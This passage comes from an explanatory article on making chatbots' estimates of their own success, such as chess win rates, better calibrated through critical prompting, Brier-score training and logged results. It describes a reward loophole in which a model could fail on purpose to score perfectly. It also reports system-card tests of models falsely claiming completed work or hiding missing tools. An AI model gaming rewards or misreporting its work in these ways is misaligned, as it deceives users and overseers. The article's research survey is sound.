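A single conversation can't show how much each contributed. Nobody knows whether Gemini would have backed down if Caruso had given it the results in a neutral table, or if he had said the same thing after two wins by other chatbots. Nor does anyone know whether it would have abandoned a true claim, such as that it could name the pieces. Google has since released newer Gemini models, and running these controls on the current one would show how it reacts to criticism, but not necessarily why the earlier model called off the match.

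## Ways to get a more accurate self-assessment

A chatbot's claims about its playing strength can become more accurate even if its play doesn't improve. A user can word the question differently, and a developer can train the model to state more accurate probabilities. Software can also compute a win rate from logged games, so the number doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Most of the evidence on prompting and training comes from coding tasks and quiz questions.

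### Asking the model to look for faults

Prompting is the easiest approach because it doesn't change the model's network. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested prompting on 100 coding tasks that required changing an average of 107 lines of code. After a model wrote a solution, a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct. The reviewer could read the whole project but couldn't run the tests.

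Reviewers built on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average, but only 35% of the solutions worked. The predicted and actual success rates were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In another version, the prompt told the reviewer to search for bugs before giving its estimate. One failed solution was supposed to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer found the one-line change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer read further, noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

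| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, ordinary review | 39 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| Overconfidence, bug-finding review | 26 points | 40 points | 20 points |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score, bug-finding review | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score from always stating the true success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

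The bug-finding prompt cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points, at roughly twice the cost per review. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for working solutions (11 points) and faulty ones (12 points), so the estimates were no more useful for deciding which solutions to trust.

The other two models, Gemini and Claude, lowered their estimates more for faulty solutions than for working ones. Gemini's fell by 18 points for faulty solutions and 5 for working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. That would mean the models had become better at telling faulty solutions from working ones, but there were so few working solutions that the differences could be due to chance.

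The last two rows of the table are less encouraging (the final row is calculated from the success rates). Even with the better prompt, every model had a worse Brier score than it would have got by stating its overall success rate each time, although a model would need to know that rate to do so.

Kaddour and colleagues also corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success. If solutions that the model rates at 80% work only 40% of the time, the curve turns 80% into 40%. This reduced the calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug-finding prompt. If they fitted the curve to the same 100 tasks they tested it on, the error would probably be larger on new tasks. Still, correcting the estimates using past results improved this model's calibration more than asking it to be critical. Neither method improved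 its discrimination, and Platt scaling couldn't have, because a rising curve keeps the estimates in the same order.

A model can also become too pessimistic. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged unfinished attempts, its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, although 27% of the attempts eventually succeeded. The later average was closer to the actual success rate, but the estimates had become almost useless for telling successes from failures, as their AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

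Estimates made before any code existed tended to separate successes from failures better than ordinary reviews of the finished work. Kaddour and colleagues state this without qualification in their conference abstract, but add in the full paper that the differences weren't always significant. Gemini's advance estimates averaged 99%, so asking early didn't fix its overconfidence. Xu and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o when they asked for its confidence separately from its answers.

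The chess equivalent of the bug-finding prompt would be to ask a chatbot how it might lose before asking for its chance of winning. This might have reduced the boasting before the Atari matches, but it could also lead a strong model to underestimate its chances against a weak opponent. The prompt also wouldn't include the model's actual win rate.

### Rewarding an accurate probability

Developers can instead train a model so that an accurate probability earns the highest reward. The Brier score makes this possible. Suppose a model has a true probability p of succeeding and states a probability q. Its reward is minus the squared error, so it gets −(1 − q)² if it succeeds and −q² if it fails. On average, it gets

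−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²
= −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the second line depends on q, and it is highest when q equals p. A model with a 20% chance of beating an engine loses 0.65 points on average if it claims 90%, and 0.16 if it claims 20%. The developer doesn't need to know the true probability, because the results of many attempts are enough to move the model's estimate towards it.

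*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to the number a language model writes to state its confidence. After answering a question, the model assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the squared error each number would produce, averages these errors weighted by the model's probabilities, and adjusts the network to reduce the average. If the model is right on two-thirds of a certain kind of question, training pushes it towards writing "67".

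The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. They tested the models on HotpotQA and four other question sets, which covered trivia, school maths, common misconceptions and questions with unstated reasoning steps. The last two columns are averages over those four sets, calculated from the paper's results.

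| Model | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48 → 4 points | 23 → 13 points | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen | 63 → 42 points | 31 → 25 points | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral | 68 → 10 points | 38 → 21 points | 0.52 → 0.65 |

The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. Qwen's calibration error on school maths was still 13 points. The rise in AUROC shows that the training did more than lower every estimate equally, which is a better result than GPT-5.2-Codex's response to the bug-finding prompt.

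### Keeping the model from failing on purpose

The Brier reward has a loophole when a model can influence whether it succeeds. A chess model rewarded only for accurate forecasts could predict a 0% chance of winning, lose on purpose, and get a perfect score every time. A quiz model could do the same by deliberately answering wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed this loophole by adding one point for a correct answer. A model that states its true probability p then gets an average reward of

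p − p(1 − p) = p²

The average score increases with p, the chance that the answer is right, so the model does best by choosing the likeliest answer and stating its confidence honestly. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, while a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence scores zero. Some other rules that reward honest probabilities can make failing on purpose the better choice. With the logarithmic score, for example, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19, while a deliberate mistake would still score zero.

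Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It learned to write an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then a confidence figure. The researchers compared it with a model trained only to give correct answers, and tested both on six unfamiliar question sets.

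| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets | Calibration error, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

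The model trained only for correctness seems to have claimed nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to about 100 in both settings, and its AUROC on the unfamiliar sets was at chance. Adding the Brier reward almost eliminated this overconfidence on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

On unfamiliar questions, the reward roughly halved the calibration error to 21 points, which is still large. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems instead, the error was 10 points on maths and 25 on other subjects. A variant that first learned from worked examples of uncertainty analysis reduced the error on other subjects to 18 points, but its accuracy on them fell from 51% to 44%. The HotpotQA model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers on unfamiliar questions, much as both sides in the policy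 debates expected to win.

The same experiment gives a direct comparison with prompting. Telling the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on unfamiliar sets from 46 points to 39. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of only 26 points even without writing out that analysis. For these small models, changing the reward helped much more than changing the instructions. (Fang and colleagues got only a modest improvement from replaying past results in the prompt.)

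In both training experiments, the models stated their confidence after choosing an answer. Forecasting a chess game is harder, because the model has to assess a whole game before playing it. A developer could train this skill by having a model forecast each game, play it, and receive the combined reward. The opponents would need to range from very weak to very strong. If the model played only Stockfish, it could get a nearly perfect forecasting score by always predicting defeat, and might then predict defeat against a beginner too.

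### Computing the win rate outside the model

The third approach uses a record of past games instead of the model's judgement. Software records every game the chatbot plays, along with the opponent and the result, and looks up the relevant games when a user asks how well it plays.

Suppose a chatbot has won 3 of 40 logged games against Video Chess. Adding one win and one loss, as in the estimate for the drawing game, gives 4/42, or about 10%. The software should also report the uncertainty, since the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. If the log contains no games against that opponent but both players have ratings from the same pool, the Elo formula can give an estimate. If neither method works, the accurate answer is that there is no record.

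The software can then either pass the figure to the model, which words the reply, or insert the figure into the reply directly. Passing it to the model makes the conversation more natural and lets the model explain why it tends to lose. But the model may ignore the figure, as GPT-4.1 largely ignored its results in the contract experiment, or drop it when the user objects. Inserting the figure directly avoids these problems, although the model could still contradict it in the next sentence. Neither option changes the model, so the same chatbot could overstate its ability again in an app that has no access to the log.

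A record of a chatbot's past games against each engine can clearly show which opponents it usually beats, because it may win 90% of its games against one engine and 5% against another. The record can't be used to predict which of the next ten games against the same engine the chatbot will win, but correcting a boast about playing strength rarely requires that.

The logged games have to match the game the user is asking about in a few ways:

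- They need to come from the same version of the model, with the same reasoning setting.
- The harness has to be the same, since a change of harness alone made a large difference to GPT-4o's results against a random player.
- The opponents have to be the same or of known relative strength. A 90% win rate against beginners says little about a club player.
- The log has to include forfeits and abandoned games. If users give up when the chatbot loses track of the board, a log of finished games will make it look too strong.

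A log of 400 games may contain only 40 with the right version, setting and opponent. If the chatbot won half of those 40, its true win rate could be from about 35% to 65%, compared with 45% to 55% if all 400 games were usable.

When there are too few games, a separate model could estimate the chance of success. Li and colleagues trained Llama to judge GPT-4o's answers, and its confidence was better calibrated than GPT-4o's own, with an average error of 10 points rather than 16. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the results of their correctness-only model. Its error on the unfamiliar sets was 24 points, slightly worse than the 21 points of the model trained to assess itself. Apparently, estimating a model's chance of success reasonably well doesn't require privileged access to that model's workings.

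*Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies a similar idea to contests between models. A separate rater predicted how often people would prefer one version of Google's Gemma model to another on 900 prompts, and its predictions were closer to the human votes after training. But predicting which written reply people will prefer is quite different from predicting who will win a chess game.

### How an update makes the record stale

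A chatbot's record in past games may no longer apply after its developer changes the model, which happens often. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) shows how much such a change can affect play. It compares a small Qwen model before and after training on a simple board game, in an arena where an illegal or unreadable move loses the game.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
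| Games | 160 | 154 |
| Games forfeited | 121 | 0 |
| Elo rating in the arena | 1287 | 1525 |
| Draws against a fast frontier model | 0 | 16 of 16 |

Against an opponent rated 1400, the model's expected score is 0.34 under its old rating and 0.67 under its new one. Someone who relied on the old record would expect the model to lose most of the points in a matchup where it is now the favourite. According to the paper, the ratings depend on the order of the games, so the difference between them is more informative than either number.

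Most updates to a commercial chatbot aren't aimed at a board game, so their effect on its play is harder to guess. Newer models can even be worse at chess, as GPT-5.5's low rating on the Lichess-based leaderboard suggests. A product name also isn't enough to identify the version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the scores published at launch did. It also warns against directly comparing scores from different system cards, since the tests and grading methods change.

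After an update, the software could still count the old version's games, but at a reduced weight, as it would another system's results. Suppose the old version won 20 of 40 games and each now counts as a quarter of a game, which makes five wins in ten. If the new version then wins nine of its first ten games, the combined estimate is 14/20, or 70%. The right weight depends on how much the update changed the model's play, which is unknown until the new version has played. A developer could run a standard set of games after each update, before the chatbot quotes any figure.

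### What developers measured in 2026

Two system cards from September 2026 report tests of whether models misrepresent their work. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, OpenAI counted false claims about completed actions, available tools, checks and work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Another test gave the model a task that would normally need a web search, but no search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report that the tool was missing ten times as often as Astra.

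Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But when it answered factual questions without access to sources, it declined less often than Mythos 5 did and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A model can therefore become more truthful about whether it has finished a task without becoming more cautious about answering factual questions.

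A false claim about tools is fairly close to Gemini's claim that it resembled a chess engine, so progress on these tests might make claims like Gemini's less common. But none of the tests measures whether a model can predict its own success. A chatbot could truthfully say that it has no chess engine and still give itself a 90% chance of beating one. The contents list of Anthropic's card includes sections on factual hallucinations and misleading users, but none on predicting success at a task. A developer could easily add such a test, because it already runs the model on many tasks and would only need to ask the model for its probability of success before each one.

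### Attempts with games

Of the three approaches, training has come closest to a test on games. Hathidara's training method, for example, used text-based games. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) describes a language model for the board game Go that learned to predict win rates for possible moves. (Atari is also a Go term for a threat to capture on the next move, and the paper has nothing to do with the console.)

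The Go model learned its win rates from KataGo, a very strong Go engine. About 45% of those win rates were below 1% or above 99%, and the model's predictions also clustered near the extremes. Win rates that extreme may be reasonable for strong players, who seldom lose a big lead, but a weak player can easily lose from a position that KataGo rates as a near-certain win. A chatbot trained this way could become more accurate about positions and still be badly overconfident about its own games. To judge its own chances, it would need to learn from the results of games it had played itself.

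*The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) uses the Brier score, among other measures, to evaluate the outcome predictor of an agent that plays a Chinese card game. It also checks the predictor's calibration at different stages of play. The agent isn't a chatbot, but the same checks would work on a chatbot's forecasts.

Researchers have also predicted game results from external records, as in *GENSTRAT*, but they didn't ask the models for forecasts. Nobody seems to have published a board-game test in which a chatbot used its logged win rate to answer a user, or one in which a bug-finding prompt changed its forecast.

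Public leaderboards could supply some of the records, but they don't cover every model. Joshi listed Kaggle's chess scores as an outside measure of the models he tested on Regent Chess, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model he tested most thoroughly, had no score there.
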